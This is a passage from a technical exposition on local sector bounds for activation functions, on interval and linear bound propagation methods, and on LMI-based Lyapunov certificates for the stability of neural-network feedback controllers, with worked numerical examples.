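| interval | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | where $\beta$ comes from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $[0.5, 1.5]$ | 0.287 | 0.599 | left end |
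| $[0, 2]$ | 0.202 | 0.762 | left end |
| $[-1, 3]$ | 0.117 | 0.816 | tangent point |
| $[-4, 6]$ | 0.048 | 0.816 | tangent point |

In the three-neuron network with $|x| \le 1$, the first neuron has the interval $[0, 2]$ and the second $[-2, 0]$. By symmetry, both have the sector $[0.202, 0.762]$.

The lower slopes are far below the $\alpha = 0.762$ of a neuron that rests at zero with the same half-width of 1. Most of this reduction comes from tanh itself rather than from loose bounds. The derivative of tanh at $v = 1$ is only 0.420, so the neuron responds weakly even to tiny deviations. An unstable plant needs a minimum gain, and biases that push tanh neurons towards saturation reduce the gain available.

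Yin and colleagues use the same endpoint formula for $\alpha$ but set $\beta = 1$, noting that a tighter $\beta$ is possible. On $[0, 2]$, the tighter $\beta$ reduces the sector's width from 0.798 to 0.559, which can help when too much gain would destabilise the loop. Even on an unbounded interval, $\beta$ can be less than 1, because no chord from $v_* = 1$ has a slope above 0.816. The maximum slope is about 0.582 for $v_* = 2$ and 0.439 for $v_* = 3$.

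The tangent point $t$ has no simple formula, but bisection finds it, because $t$ lies between $-v_*$ and 0 and $\varphi'(v) - s(v)$ changes sign exactly once in that interval. A slightly wrong $t$ gives a slope slightly below the peak, which is not a valid $\beta$ for a proof. The derivative at the right-hand end $b$ of the last bracket is valid, because the derivative of tanh increases on the negative axis, so $\varphi'(b) \ge \varphi'(t) = s(t)$. For $v_* = 1$, stopping as early as $b = -0.45$ gives $\beta \approx 0.822$, which is only slightly loose.

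### Sigmoid

The sigmoid $\sigma(v)$ is a rescaled and shifted tanh:

$$\sigma(v) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \tanh\!\left(\tfrac{v}{2}\right).$$

The constant cancels in every chord, so we can find the sigmoid sector by halving $v_*$, $l$ and $u$, computing the tanh sector for those values, and dividing both slopes by 4. A sigmoid neuron that rests at 0 on $[-2, 2]$ has the sector $[0.190, 0.250]$. One that rests at 2 on $[0, 4]$ has $[0.051, 0.190]$, a quarter of the tanh sector computed above.

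Fazlyab and colleagues list the sigmoid's global slope bound as $[0, 1]$. This bound is correct, but its upper limit is four times larger than necessary because the sigmoid's steepest slope is $1/4$.

Because the sigmoid does not pass through the origin, Drummond, Turner and Duncan (2021), in *Reduced-Order Neural Network Synthesis with Robustness Guarantees*, shift the function, which means working with $\sigma(v) - 1/2$. The shift alone is enough only for neurons whose input is zero at $x = 0$, and a network of ordinary sigmoids has few of these, even if all biases are zero. With zero biases, every first-layer neuron outputs $1/2$ at $x = 0$, so the input to a second-layer neuron is half the sum of its incoming weights. For the same reason, the control input at $x = 0$ is usually non-zero, and then the origin may not be an equilibrium.

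Ma and colleagues assume zero biases and $\varphi(0) = 0$. They list the sigmoid as a possible activation function, but only its shifted version fits these assumptions. The shift is unnecessary with an offset sector at each neuron's actual resting point.

### ReLU, case by case

ReLU is convex, so its chord slopes from a fixed centre never decrease from left to right. The ends of the interval therefore give both bounds, $\alpha = s(l)$ and $\beta = s(u)$. Their values depend on where the kink at zero lies relative to the interval.

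If $l \ge 0$, the neuron is active over the whole interval, so $w = v$ and every chord has slope 1. If $u \le 0$, it is inactive over the whole interval, so every chord has slope 0.

Now suppose that $l < 0 < u$, so the neuron can switch between inactive and active. If $v_* > 0$, the centre $(v_*, v_*)$ lies on the rising part of the graph. Chords from it to other active points have slope 1, and the flattest chord, to $(l, 0)$, has slope $v_*/(v_* - l)$. If $v_* < 0$, the centre lies on the flat part. Chords to other inactive points have slope 0, and the steepest chord, to $(u, u)$, has slope $u/(u - v_*)$. If $v_* = 0$, the centre is the kink, so chords to the left have slope 0 and chords to the right have slope 1.

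| interval | resting point | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $l \ge 0$ | any | 1 | 1 |
| $u \le 0$ | any | 0 | 0 |
| $l < 0 < u$ | $v_* > 0$ | $v_*/(v_* - l)$ | 1 |
| $l < 0 < u$ | $v_* < 0$ | 0 | $u/(u - v_*)$ |
| $l < 0 < u$ | $v_* = 0$ | 0 | 1 |

When a ReLU neuron's input interval extends by $r$ on each side of its equilibrium input $v_*$ and contains both negative and positive values, its local sector is $[v_*/r,\, 1]$ for positive $v_*$ and $[0,\, 1 - |v_*|/r]$ for negative $v_*$. For example, the sector is $[0.5, 1]$ for $v_* = 1$ on $[-1, 3]$ and $[0, 0.5]$ for $v_* = -1$ on $[-3, 1]$.

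Fazlyab and colleagues also sort neurons into always active, always inactive and unknown, but they centre the sector at the origin, so an unknown neuron always has the full sector $[0, 1]$. Moving the centre to the resting point raises the lower slope or reduces the upper one.

When $\alpha = \beta = 1$, the sector condition becomes $-(\Delta w - \Delta v)^2 \ge 0$, which forces $\Delta w = \Delta v$. Substituting this equation, or $\Delta w = 0$ for an inactive neuron, is better than passing a zero-width sector to the solver. Raising the multiplier of such a constraint never makes the inequality harder to satisfy, so the solver may make the multiplier very large and run into numerical problems.

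The clipped controller from the global-sector test,

$$u = 1 - \max(0, 1.5x + 1) + \max(0, 1.5x - 1),$$

shows these sectors in a loop. Put it on the unstable plant $x^+ = 1.2x + u$. The neurons rest at 1 and $-1$. With gains $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$, the loop factor is $1.2 - 1.5(\kappa_1 - \kappa_2)$.

For $|x| \le 2/3$ neither neuron can switch, so $\kappa_1 = 1$, $\kappa_2 = 0$ and the factor is exactly $-0.3$. For $|x| \le 1$ the intervals are $[-0.5, 2.5]$ and $[-2.5, 0.5]$, which give the sectors $[0.667, 1]$ and $[0, 0.333]$. The factor then lies between $-0.3$ and $0.7$, so the state still shrinks at every step. The same argument holds up to about $|x| = 1.18$. The real loop converges from any start with $|x| < 5$. The bounds certify only part of this range because, as in the global test, they allow the first neuron's smallest gain to occur together with the second's largest, which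 never happens.

### A ReLU network without biases

If all biases are zero and the state rests at the origin, every neuron rests at $v_* = 0$. The last row of the table then applies to each neuron whose interval extends to both sides of zero. For these neurons, the local sector equals the global one however small the region is, as in the earlier two-neuron ReLU loop.

If the plant is not stable on its own and the controller has no linear path alongside its neurons, this rules out using separate sectors to certify any region around the origin.

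A linear system in feedback with bias-free ReLUs behaves the same way at every scale, so it has no distinct local behaviour that a smaller region could capture. *Stability Analysis of Feedback Systems with ReLU Nonlinearities via Semialgebraic Set Representation* (Nishinaka, Saeki and colleagues, 2024) proves that local and global asymptotic stability are equivalent for such systems in continuous time. ReLU satisfies $\max(0, av) = a\max(0, v)$ for every $a \ge 0$, so multiplying the initial state by $a$ multiplies the entire trajectory by $a$. If all trajectories from a small ball around the origin converge to zero, so do their enlarged copies, which cover the whole space. The same argument works in discrete time.

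A bias-free ReLU loop that is locally stable is also globally stable, but separate sector bounds on each neuron may not be enough to prove either. A proof may then need constraints that describe ReLU more exactly, which Nishinaka and colleagues go on to use. Kamal and colleagues assume a local sector for both tanh and ReLU in a network without biases. The local sector can be a real improvement on the global one for their tanh neurons, but the two are the same for ReLU neurons that can switch between active and inactive.

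Biases can move every ReLU neuron's equilibrium input away from its kink. No neuron then switches within a small enough region around the equilibrium, so all sectors have zero width and the network is exactly affine there. Stability in that region can be checked by computing eigenvalues. The neurons closest to their kinks limit the size of the region. For example, a neuron with an equilibrium input of 0.01 and an interval of half-width 0.1 around it has the sector $[0.1, 1]$.

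### Leaky ReLU and ELU

Drummond and colleagues treat leaky ReLU, with its slope $\ell$ for negative inputs, as a ReLU plus a linear term, which here means

$$\varphi(v) = \ell v + (1 - \ell)\max(0, v).$$

Each chord slope is then $\ell$ plus $(1 - \ell)$ times the ReLU slope, so every entry in the table converts by this formula. An always-inactive neuron has the sector $[\ell, \ell]$. A neuron that can switch and rests at $v_* > 0$ has the lower slope $(v_* - \ell l)/(v_* - l)$. A neuron that rests at the kink has the sector $[\ell, 1]$, which is also the global sector that *Synthesis of Stabilizing Recurrent Equilibrium Network Controllers* (2022) lists. As with ReLU, shrinking the region does not narrow this sector.

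The exponential linear unit (ELU) equals $v$ for positive inputs and $a(e^v - 1)$ for negative ones. It is convex when $0 < a \le 1$, so the endpoint rule gives both slopes in that case. Its global sector is $[0, \max(1, a)]$. Fazlyab and colleagues state $[0, 1]$ for every $a > 0$, which is wrong for $a > 1$ because the slope just left of zero is close to $a$.

### GELU and SiLU

Fazlyab and colleagues also write that all commonly used activation functions are gradients of convex functions, which in one dimension means that they never decrease. But two popular functions, SiLU and GELU, decrease over part of their domain. SiLU is $v\,\sigma(v)$, and GELU is $v\,\Phi(v)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. SiLU is near zero for very negative inputs, falls to about $-0.278$ at $v \approx -1.28$ and then rises. GELU has a similar dip.

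For a neuron whose equilibrium input is zero, the chord slope is $\sigma(v)$ for SiLU and $\Phi(v)$ for GELU. Both increase with $v$, so their values at the ends of the interval are the exact bounds. On $[-2, 2]$ these are about $[0.119, 0.881]$ for SiLU and $[0.023, 0.977]$ for GELU.

The endpoint formulas can fail when $v_*$ is not zero. For SiLU with $v_* = -1$ on $[-5, 0]$, the chord slopes at the two ends are about $-0.059$ and 0.269, but the smallest chord slope is about $-0.067$, near $v = -3.6$. A sector with $\alpha = -0.059$ would exclude points that the neuron can reach, so a certificate based on it would prove nothing about the network. The correct sector contains a gain of zero, so the bounds allow the neuron's output to stay constant when its input changes.

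The remedy is a numerical search, which Yin and colleagues allow as an alternative to formulas. The true minimum usually falls between two samples, but a bound on the second derivative limits the resulting error. If $|\varphi''| \le M$ on the interval, then $s(v)$ changes at a rate of at most $M/2$. On a grid with spacing $h$ that includes both ends, no point is farther than $h/2$ from a sample, so the true extremes differ from the sampled ones by at most $Mh/4$. Subtracting this margin from the smallest sampled value and adding it to the largest gives bounds that hold on the whole interval.

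For SiLU, the second derivative is bounded in magnitude by $M = 0.5$. With $h = 0.01$, the margin is 0.00125, and 501 samples give the sector $[-0.068, 0.271]$ for the example, with both endpoints rounded outwards. The same procedure works for any activation whose second derivative has a known bound, such as GELU, for which $M \approx 0.798$.

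## Computing the pre-activation intervals

A local sector is valid only if its interval contains every pre-activation that the neuron can reach from the chosen region. For the first layer, the interval follows directly from the weights. Intervals for later layers are harder to compute because the inputs to those layers have already passed through other activation functions.

### One layer at a time

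Interval bound propagation starts from the region size $\delta$ at the first layer. Yin and colleagues allow $\delta$ to differ between neurons. The propagation can also start from a box of states, $|x_j - x_{*,j}| \le \rho_j$. The pre-activation interval of first-layer neuron $i$ then has half-width $\sum_j |W^1_{ij}|\rho_j$, which is exact because the pre-activation reaches each endpoint at a corner of the box.

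Two steps then take the intervals from each layer to the next.

1. Push each interval through the activation function. Tanh, sigmoid and ReLU never decrease, so $v \in [l, u]$ gives $w \in [\varphi(l), \varphi(u)]$.
2. Write the output interval of neuron $j$ as a centre $c_j$ and a half-width $r_j$. A neuron in the next layer with incoming weights $y$ and bias $b$ has $v = y^\top w + b$. Each $w_j$ can move this sum by at most $|y_j|r_j$, so

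$$y^\top c + b - \sum_j |y_j|\,r_j \;\le\; v \;\le\; y^\top c + b + \sum_j |y_j|\,r_j.$$

In the three-neuron network with $|x| \le 1$, the first neuron has $v_1 \in [0, 2]$ and therefore $w_1 \in [0, 0.964]$, with centre and half-width both 0.482. The second has $w_2 \in [-0.964, 0]$. The third neuron's input is $v_3 = w_1 + w_2$, so its interval has centre 0 and half-width 0.964, which gives $[-0.964, 0.964]$. At equilibrium $w_1$ is 0.762, which is above the centre of its interval. Intervals after the first layer are usually asymmetric around the equilibrium, even when the first-layer intervals are symmetric, and the sector formulas have to allow for that.

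The method is sound by induction. If a layer's true outputs lie in their intervals, the formula covers every sum they could form, so the next layer's pre-activations also lie in their intervals. The induction starts by assuming that the first-layer pre-activations stay within their chosen intervals, and the certificate has to prove this separately.

Step 1 needs a change for SiLU and GELU because these functions dip to a minimum. If the input interval contains the point where the minimum occurs, the lower end of the output interval has to be the minimum value rather than the smaller of the two endpoint values.

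The whole process takes about as much computation as evaluating the network twice, so one can repeat it for every $\delta$ in a search. Ma and colleagues still used this method in 2025, with first-layer intervals symmetric about the equilibrium.

### Losing the cancellations

The interval for $v_3$ above happens to be exact, because $w_1$ and $w_2$ both rise with $x$ and both have positive weights. Opposite signs change this. Consider the loop

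$$x^+ = 1.1x - 0.5\tanh(3w_1 - 2w_2), \qquad w_1 = w_2 = \tanh(x).$$

The two first-layer neurons always have the same output, so the second-layer pre-activation is $3w_1 - 2w_2 = \tanh(x)$. For $|x| \le 1$, its true range is $\pm 0.762$. Interval bound propagation gives $\pm(3 + 2)\tanh(1) \approx \pm 3.808$, which is five times too wide. To reach the upper end, $w_1$ would have to be $0.762$ while $w_2$ is $-0.762$, which would require $x = 1$ and $x = -1$ at the same time.

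The wider interval lowers the second-layer neuron's $\alpha$ from 0.843 to 0.262. To see what this does to the loop, write each neuron as a gain. The first-layer gains $s_1$ and $s_2$ lie in $[0.762, 1]$, the second-layer gain $s_3$ lies in $[\alpha, 1]$, and

$$x^+ = \big(1.1 - 0.5\,s_3(3s_1 - 2s_2)\big)\,x.$$

The total gain $s_3(3s_1 - 2s_2)$ must exceed 0.2 for the state to shrink. Within the sectors, the bracket is smallest at $s_1 = 0.762$ and $s_2 = 1$, where it equals 0.285. With the exact interval, the lowest total gain is $0.843 \times 0.285 \approx 0.240$, which is enough. With the propagated interval, it is only 0.075, so no certificate based on the resulting sectors can exist.

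Repeating the calculation for other radii shows that separate sectors cannot certify a radius beyond about 0.69 with propagated intervals, or about 1.04 with exact ones. An LMI with one multiplier per neuron cannot exceed these limits and may certify only a smaller radius. The true radius is about 3.81, where $\tanh(\tanh(x)) = 0.2x$.

So exact intervals recover only a small part of the loss in this loop. Even if the second-layer neuron were linear, the first-layer sectors would still allow $3s_1 - 2s_2$ to fall to 0.2 at a radius of about 1.08. Ruling out that combination requires either a constraint that links the two neurons or, since they are identical here, merging them. The merged neuron has an outgoing weight of 1 and a lowest total gain of $\tanh(\tanh(r))/r$, which certifies every radius up to the true one. However, trained networks rarely contain exact duplicates.

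*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller et al., 2023) explains the loosening for networks without activation functions. If the inputs vary by up to $\epsilon$ in each coordinate, the exact half-widths after two layers are the row sums of $|W^2W^1|\epsilon$, while interval bound propagation gives the row sums of $|W^2||W^1|\epsilon$. Interval bound propagation takes absolute values before multiplying the matrices, which prevents positive and negative terms from cancelling. In the loop above, the exact calculation gives $|3 - 2| = 1$, while interval bound propagation gives $3 + 2 = 5$.

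They define tightness as the half-width of the exact interval divided by that of the propagated interval. For two layers of random Gaussian weights, it falls roughly as one over the square root of the hidden width. The controllers of Yin and colleagues have hidden layers of width 32, for which the formula gives a tightness of about 0.22, so the propagated intervals would be about 4.5 times too wide on average. Tightness also falls exponentially with depth. With six weight matrices and hidden widths of at least 32, it is at most 0.011 by their bound.

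Trained weights aren't random, and training can also tighten the intervals. Mao and colleagues compare small image classifiers on CIFAR-10. A network trained against adversarial inputs had a tightness of 0.001 and an accuracy of 81.2%, while one trained on the interval bounds had a tightness of 0.803 and an accuracy of 63.0%. A controller may lose less performance, but its weights are constrained in the same way. In a two-layer linear network, the intervals are exact for every input box only if all paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign.

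In the example loop, interval bound propagation gives an interval five times wider than the exact one however small the region is, but the sector's width shrinks with roughly the square of the interval's width. For $|x| \le 0.1$, the exact interval of $\pm 0.0997$ gives a sector of width 0.003, and the propagated interval of $\pm 0.498$ gives one of width 0.075. The second sector is more than 20 times wider but still narrow enough to certify the loop. This helps to explain why interval bound propagation suffices for small regions but limits how far they can be enlarged.

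### Linear bounds that keep the state

A better method must account for the fact that $w_1$ and $w_2$ depend on the same $x$. Linear bound propagation does this by bounding each activation above and below by straight lines, then writing the resulting bounds in terms of the network's input before computing any numerical values. The best-known version is CROWN (2018), and later methods build on it.

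In the example loop, tanh on $[-1, 1]$ lies between the lines $0.816x - 0.055$ and $0.816x + 0.055$. To bound $3w_1 - 2w_2$ from above, take the upper line for $w_1$ and the lower line for $w_2$:

$$3w_1 - 2w_2 \;\le\; 3(0.816x + 0.055) - 2(0.816x - 0.055) \;=\; 0.816x + 0.275.$$

The terms in $x$ cancel, leaving only the small errors, which add up with a factor of five. The range shrinks from $\pm 3.808$ to about $\pm 1.09$. The lowest total gain rises to 0.208, just above the critical value, and the limit on the certified radius rises from 0.69 to about 1.01. For tanh neurons that rest at zero, the error term shrinks with the cube of the interval's width, so linear bounds are almost exact on small regions.

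For a ReLU that can switch, with $l < 0 < u$, the upper line joins $(l, 0)$ to $(u, u)$. The lower line passes through the origin and can have any slope between 0 and 1. CROWN chooses this slope by a simple rule, while a later version, α-CROWN, tunes the slopes of all neurons together by gradient descent. This α is the slope of the lower line, not the lower sector bound. Every slope in the range gives a valid bound, so the descent can be stopped at any time.

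Linear bound propagation applies to many activation functions and runs well on graphics processors. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) use it to verify a related certificate. This certificate is a neural network that is non-negative on a set of states that the control input can keep the system inside. The conditions on this network involve its gradient as well as its value, so they extend the linear bounds to products of layer derivatives. They use these bounds instead of solvers that work with the exact nonlinear formula and scale poorly with network size, and they split the region where the bounds are too loose.

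Linear bounds require a starting region of states, but Yin and colleagues specify only the first-layer intervals. These intervals define such a region because the first-layer pre-activations are linear in the state. Neuron $i$ stays within $\delta$ of its equilibrium value when $|W^1_i(x - x_*)| \le \delta$, where $W^1_i$ is row $i$ of the first weight matrix. Together, these conditions describe a polytope of states, and any method may compute its bounds over that polytope. This is useful for the pendulum controller because its 32 first-layer pre-activations depend on only two state variables, whereas interval bound propagation treats all 32 as independent.

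### Linear programs and exact bounds

An optimiser can use all the inequalities at once instead of picking one line on each side. For a ReLU whose input can change sign, these are $w \ge 0$, $w \ge v$ and the upper line. Each neuron needs two linear programs, one to maximise its pre-activation subject to these inequalities and one to minimise it. Once fully converged, α-CROWN gives nearly the same bounds.

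A ReLU network can be written exactly as a set of linear constraints by adding a binary variable for each ReLU that indicates whether the neuron is on or off. A mixed-integer solver then finds the true minimum and maximum of each pre-activation. The encoding requires valid intervals for the neurons, so a faster method has to compute those first. Tanh is not piecewise linear, so it has no such exact encoding.

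In *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*, Sosnin and Tsay (2024) compare these methods on ReLU networks trained to imitate model predictive control, which chooses each input by solving an optimisation problem over the next few time steps. The plant has four states and two inputs. They trained 100 networks with six layers of 10 neurons and 100 with a single layer of 60, and bounded the output over the largest region in which the original controller can keep the state.

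| method | width, 6 × 10 | time (s) | width, 1 × 60 | time (s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| interval bound propagation | 130.3 | 0.04 | 32.6 | 0.0004 |
| CROWN | 51.6 | 0.02 | 30.8 | 0.05 |
| α-CROWN | 36.5 | 2.89 | 30.4 | 0.53 |
| linear programs, standard | 33.4 | 0.67 | 30.4 | 0.31 |
| linear programs, tightened | 26.5 | 3.35 | 28.8 | 2.04 |
| exact, mixed-integer | 22.8 | 5.47 | 28.8 | 0.26 |

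The tightened linear programs get a stronger relaxation by splitting each neuron's weighted sum into four parts and bounding each part separately. On the deep networks, interval bound propagation gives intervals 5.7 times wider than the exact range, and CROWN removes most of the excess without taking longer. On the networks with a single hidden layer, the intervals from interval bound propagation are 13% too wide, and computing the exact range takes a quarter of a second. The input regions in these comparisons are large, so the gaps may be smaller around an equilibrium, where few neurons switch.

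Sosnin and Tsay also unrolled the loop over several time steps, which turns the plant and controller into one much deeper network. If the controller works, the true range should shrink from step to step, but only the exact bounds did, and all the others grew. Computing the exact bounds over four steps took 1,126 seconds on average for the deep networks. A Lyapunov certificate avoids this problem because it examines only one step, so the intervals have to be propagated only through the controller's layers.

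If a mixed-integer solver is stopped early, it returns the best value it has found and a proven upper bound. Only the proven bound is a valid endpoint for the interval.

### Polytopes and semidefinite bounds

Even exact intervals form a box around a layer's outputs, and the outputs may fill only a thin slice of that box. Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026), in *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, propagate a polytope through a ReLU network instead. Their procedure, published in May 2026, handles the layers in order:

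1. Compute starting intervals by interval bound propagation.
2. Choose a list of directions $a$ in the space of the layer's outputs $w$. The list always contains each single neuron's output, in both signs.
3. For each direction, find the smallest provable upper bound on $a^\top w$ with a semidefinite program. It weights the quadratic constraints of the earlier neurons with non-negative multipliers, much as the stability certificate does. The bounds together define a polytope.
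4. Minimise and maximise each pre-activation of the next layer over this polytope, with two linear programs per neuron.
5. Intersect the result with the interval already known, and move on to the next layer.

The intersection in the last step is always allowed, since the true value lies in both intervals.

How much the polytope tightens the bounds depends on the extra directions. Khalife and colleagues suggest sums and differences of pairs of neurons, and the leading right-singular vectors of the next weight matrix, which are the directions that this matrix amplifies most. In the example loop, the two lines for tanh give $|w_1 - w_2| \le 0.109$. Since $3w_1 - 2w_2 = w_1 + 2(w_1 - w_2)$, adding this single difference lowers the largest value from 1.09 to $0.762 + 0.218 = 0.980$ over the polytope.

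| intervals for the example loop | range at $\lvert x\rvert \le 1$ | $\alpha$ | lowest total gain | limit on radius |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| interval bound propagation | ±3.808 | 0.262 | 0.075 | 0.69 |
| linear bounds | ±1.09 | 0.731 | 0.208 | 1.01 |
| polytope with one difference | ±0.98 | 0.768 | 0.219 | 1.02 |
| exact | ±0.762 | 0.843 | 0.240 | 1.04 |

Khalife and colleagues tested the procedure on ACAS Xu, a benchmark of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with six hidden layers. With 25 singular vectors per layer, the neuron intervals were on average 39.3% narrower than those of interval bound propagation at the fifth hidden layer and 61.9% narrower at the sixth. Adding more directions, such as pairs of neurons, raised the reduction in width at the sixth layer to 96–98%.

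The final output ranges improved less. For the first output, replacing interval bound propagation with polytope bounds, with everything else unchanged, reduced the average width from 128.2 to 93.1. α-CROWN gave an average width of 373.3, and its results improved by about a third on average across the outputs when it started from the polytope's neuron bounds.

The computation is slow. At the sixth layer, each direction took 14.2 seconds of solver time. The final step took about 258 seconds per output bound, compared with 3.1 seconds for α-CROWN to process a whole network. The directions are independent, so they can be processed in parallel, but a search over $\delta$ would repeat all of them for each new value.

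For tanh networks, Khalife and colleagues bound the outputs with a semidefinite program that uses nine quadratic constraints per neuron, without the polytope step. Whether its bounds are tighter than α-CROWN's depends on the shape of the network. On random networks, α-CROWN's ranges were up to 24.5% narrower with layers of 16 neurons and up to 26.6% wider with layers of 64. On an actual controller with 27 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 tanh neurons, the semidefinite bounds were about 1.2% tighter than α-CROWN's but took 28.5 seconds to compute instead of 3.6.

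These experiments measure output ranges rather than certified regions of attraction. Most stability examples use networks with one or two hidden layers, for which linear bounds are probably the sensible default. The more computationally demanding methods seem more worthwhile for deep ReLU networks, where a narrower interval can also be enough to tell whether a neuron switches between active and inactive.

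### Removing ReLU neurons that cannot switch

A ReLU neuron that is always active or always inactive needs no sector and can be removed from the problem. Khalife and colleagues remove an inactive neuron by deleting its bias, its row in its own layer's weight matrix, and its column in the next weight matrix. An active neuron can be removed by substituting its weighted sum into the next layer, which creates a direct path around the neuron. If the neuron is in the first layer, this path runs from the state $x$ to the second layer.

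Each removal takes one row, one column and one multiplier out of the LMI. This matters because solver time grows with the number of neurons. In the tanh tests of Khalife and colleagues with 10 inputs, it rose from 0.59 seconds for 32 neurons to 301 seconds for 384.

Substitution also restores cancellations. Change the example loop so that the first-layer neurons are ReLUs with a bias of 2 and the second has a bias of $-2$:

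$$w_1 = w_2 = \max(0, x + 2), \qquad v_3 = 3w_1 - 2w_2 - 2.$$

For $|x| \le 1$, both pre-activations lie in $[1, 3]$, so both neurons are always on. Interval bound propagation still gives $v_3 \in [-5, 5]$. After the substitution, $v_3 = 3(x + 2) - 2(x + 2) - 2 = x$, and the interval is exactly $[-1, 1]$. A tighter interval may fix the state of more neurons in the next layer, so it helps to remove neurons layer by layer as the bounds become available.

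The number of removable neurons depends on the region. Mao and colleagues report that, for the networks and input perturbations usual in image classification, only about 1% of neurons can switch. Around an equilibrium, once $\delta$ is small enough, the only neurons that can switch are those whose input at the equilibrium is exactly at a kink. Increasing $\delta$ requires recomputing the list of removed neurons, since a neuron that was fixed on the smaller region may switch on the larger one.

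### Why sampled ranges are not valid bounds

Sampling is not a safe substitute for these computations. Running the network on many states from the region and recording the smallest and largest pre-activation of each neuron gives a range that always lies inside the true one. The interval is too narrow, so the lower slope comes out too high, and the certificate may cover states from which the loop diverges.

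For the one-neuron loop $x^+ = 1.2x - \tanh(x)$ on the region $|x| \le 5.05$, the outermost 1% of the region lies beyond 4.9995, the true limit of convergence. There is a 37% chance that 100 uniformly random samples all miss this outer part. The sampled interval then gives an $\alpha$ above 0.2, and the calculation appears to prove convergence from everywhere in the region, although the state diverges when it starts at 5.02.

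This gets much worse with more states, because extremes tend to occur at corners. Suppose a pre-activation is the sum of six states, each between $-1$ and $1$. Its maximum is 6, but only about one random sample in a million exceeds 5.4. Simulated trajectories have the same problem, and they also tend to stay near the equilibrium most of the time.

A grid with a safety margin can give valid bounds, as in the numerical search for the SiLU sector. That search used 501 points for one variable, and a grid with 501 points per state would need more than $10^{16}$ points for six states. Khalife and colleagues face a similar difficulty when they fit quadratic constraints for tanh to sampled points. The fit guarantees the inequalities only at those points, so they accept a constraint only after proving separately that it holds on the whole interval.

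Samples are still useful for judging computed intervals. The true range lies between the sampled range and the computed one, so if these nearly agree, a tighter method can gain little. One can also run the certificate with the sampled intervals as an experiment. If it fails even with intervals that are too narrow, no valid intervals will make it succeed, and something other than the intervals has to change.

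## Assembling the certificate and checking that the region holds

Once every neuron has an interval and a sector, the certificate still needs a Lyapunov matrix $P$ and a multiplier for each neuron. Theorem 1 of Yin and colleagues gives two kinds of linear matrix inequality (LMI) that these must satisfy. The decrease LMI makes $V$ fall at every step as long as the sectors hold. The containment LMIs keep the ellipsoid inside the region where the sectors hold.

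### The theorem

Take the network matrix $N$ from the three-neuron example and split it into blocks. The biases cancel in the deviations from equilibrium, which leaves

$$\Delta u = N_{ux}\Delta x + N_{uw}\Delta w, \qquad \Delta v = N_{vx}\Delta x + N_{vw}\Delta w.$$

Two matrices collect these relations. $R_V$ turns $(\Delta x, \Delta w)$ into $(\Delta x, \Delta u)$, and $R_\phi$ turns it into $(\Delta v, \Delta w)$:

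$$R_V = \begin{bmatrix} I & 0 \\ N_{ux} & N_{uw} \end{bmatrix}, \qquad R_\phi = \begin{bmatrix} N_{vx} & N_{vw} \\ 0 & I \end{bmatrix}.$$

Two more hold the sector bounds and the multipliers:

$$\Psi = \begin{bmatrix} \mathrm{diag}(\beta) & -I \\ -\mathrm{diag}(\alpha) & I \end{bmatrix}, \qquad M(\lambda) = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & \mathrm{diag}(\lambda) \\ \mathrm{diag}(\lambda) & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

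The decrease LMI is

$$R_V^\top \begin{bmatrix} A^\top P A - P & A^\top P B \\ B^\top P A & B^\top P B \end{bmatrix} R_V + R_\phi^\top \Psi^\top M(\lambda) \Psi R_\phi \prec 0,$$

where $\prec 0$ means negative definite. There is also one containment LMI for each first-layer neuron,

$$\begin{bmatrix} \delta_i^2 & W_i^1 \\ W_i^{1\top} & P \end{bmatrix} \succeq 0,$$

where $W_i^1$ is row $i$ of the first weight matrix, $\delta_i$ is the half-width of that neuron's interval, and $\succeq 0$ means positive semidefinite.

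The theorem states that if a positive definite $P$ and non-negative multipliers $\lambda$ satisfy all of these, then $x_*$ is locally asymptotically stable, and the loop converges to it from every state in the ellipsoid

$$\mathcal{E} = \{x : (x - x_*)^\top P (x - x_*) \le 1\}.$$

Multiplying the decrease LMI from both sides by the vector $(\Delta x, \Delta w)$ gives the same condition as the global-sector test, except that every sector product has weight $2\lambda_i$ because $M(\lambda)$ contains each multiplier twice. Lemma 1 of the paper omits this factor of 2 from the sum. The omission is harmless because the solver chooses $\lambda$, but it matters when checking numbers by hand.

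The containment LMI comes from a short calculation. Over the ellipsoid, the largest value of $|W_i^1(x - x_*)|$ is $\sqrt{W_i^1 P^{-1} W_i^{1\top}}$, so neuron $i$ stays in its interval if

$$W_i^1 P^{-1} W_i^{1\top} \le \delta_i^2.$$

This contains the inverse of the unknown $P$. The Schur complement, a standard identity for block matrices, turns it into the equivalent form above, which is linear in $P$. Later layers need no containment LMI because interval propagation computes their intervals from those of the first layer.

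The theorem assumes that first-layer intervals are symmetric about the equilibrium. This assumption is only slightly restrictive, because the ellipsoid is symmetric about $x_*$ and would not fill the longer side of an asymmetric interval. If the controller receives a measurement $Cx$ instead of the full state, $W^1C$ replaces $W^1$.

For two states and 64 neurons, the decrease LMI has 66 rows and columns, and the unknowns are three entries of $P$ and 64 multipliers. The problem grows with the total number of neurons, which Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026) identify in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* as the main limitation of such certificates. Summarising the network by a single gain makes the test scale better but can make it much more conservative.

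### One neuron by hand

For the loop $x^+ = 1.1x - 0.5\tanh(x)$ the decrease LMI is a 2×2 matrix. With $P = 1$ and the sector $[\alpha, 1]$, it reads

$$\begin{bmatrix} 0.21 - 2\lambda\alpha & -0.55 + \lambda(1 + \alpha) \\ -0.55 + \lambda(1 + \alpha) & 0.25 - 2\lambda \end{bmatrix} \prec 0.$$

The numbers without $\lambda$ come from expanding $(1.1x - 0.5w)^2 - x^2$. On $|x| \le 4$ the lower slope is $\alpha = \tanh(4)/4 \approx 0.250$, or 0.2498 rounded down. With $\lambda = 0.7$ the matrix becomes

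$$\begin{bmatrix} -0.140 & 0.325 \\ 0.325 & -1.150 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Both diagonal entries are negative and the determinant is about 0.055, which is positive, so the matrix is negative definite. (A weight of 0.7 on the plain sector product, without the factor of 2, would leave the top-left entry at $+0.035$ and fail.)

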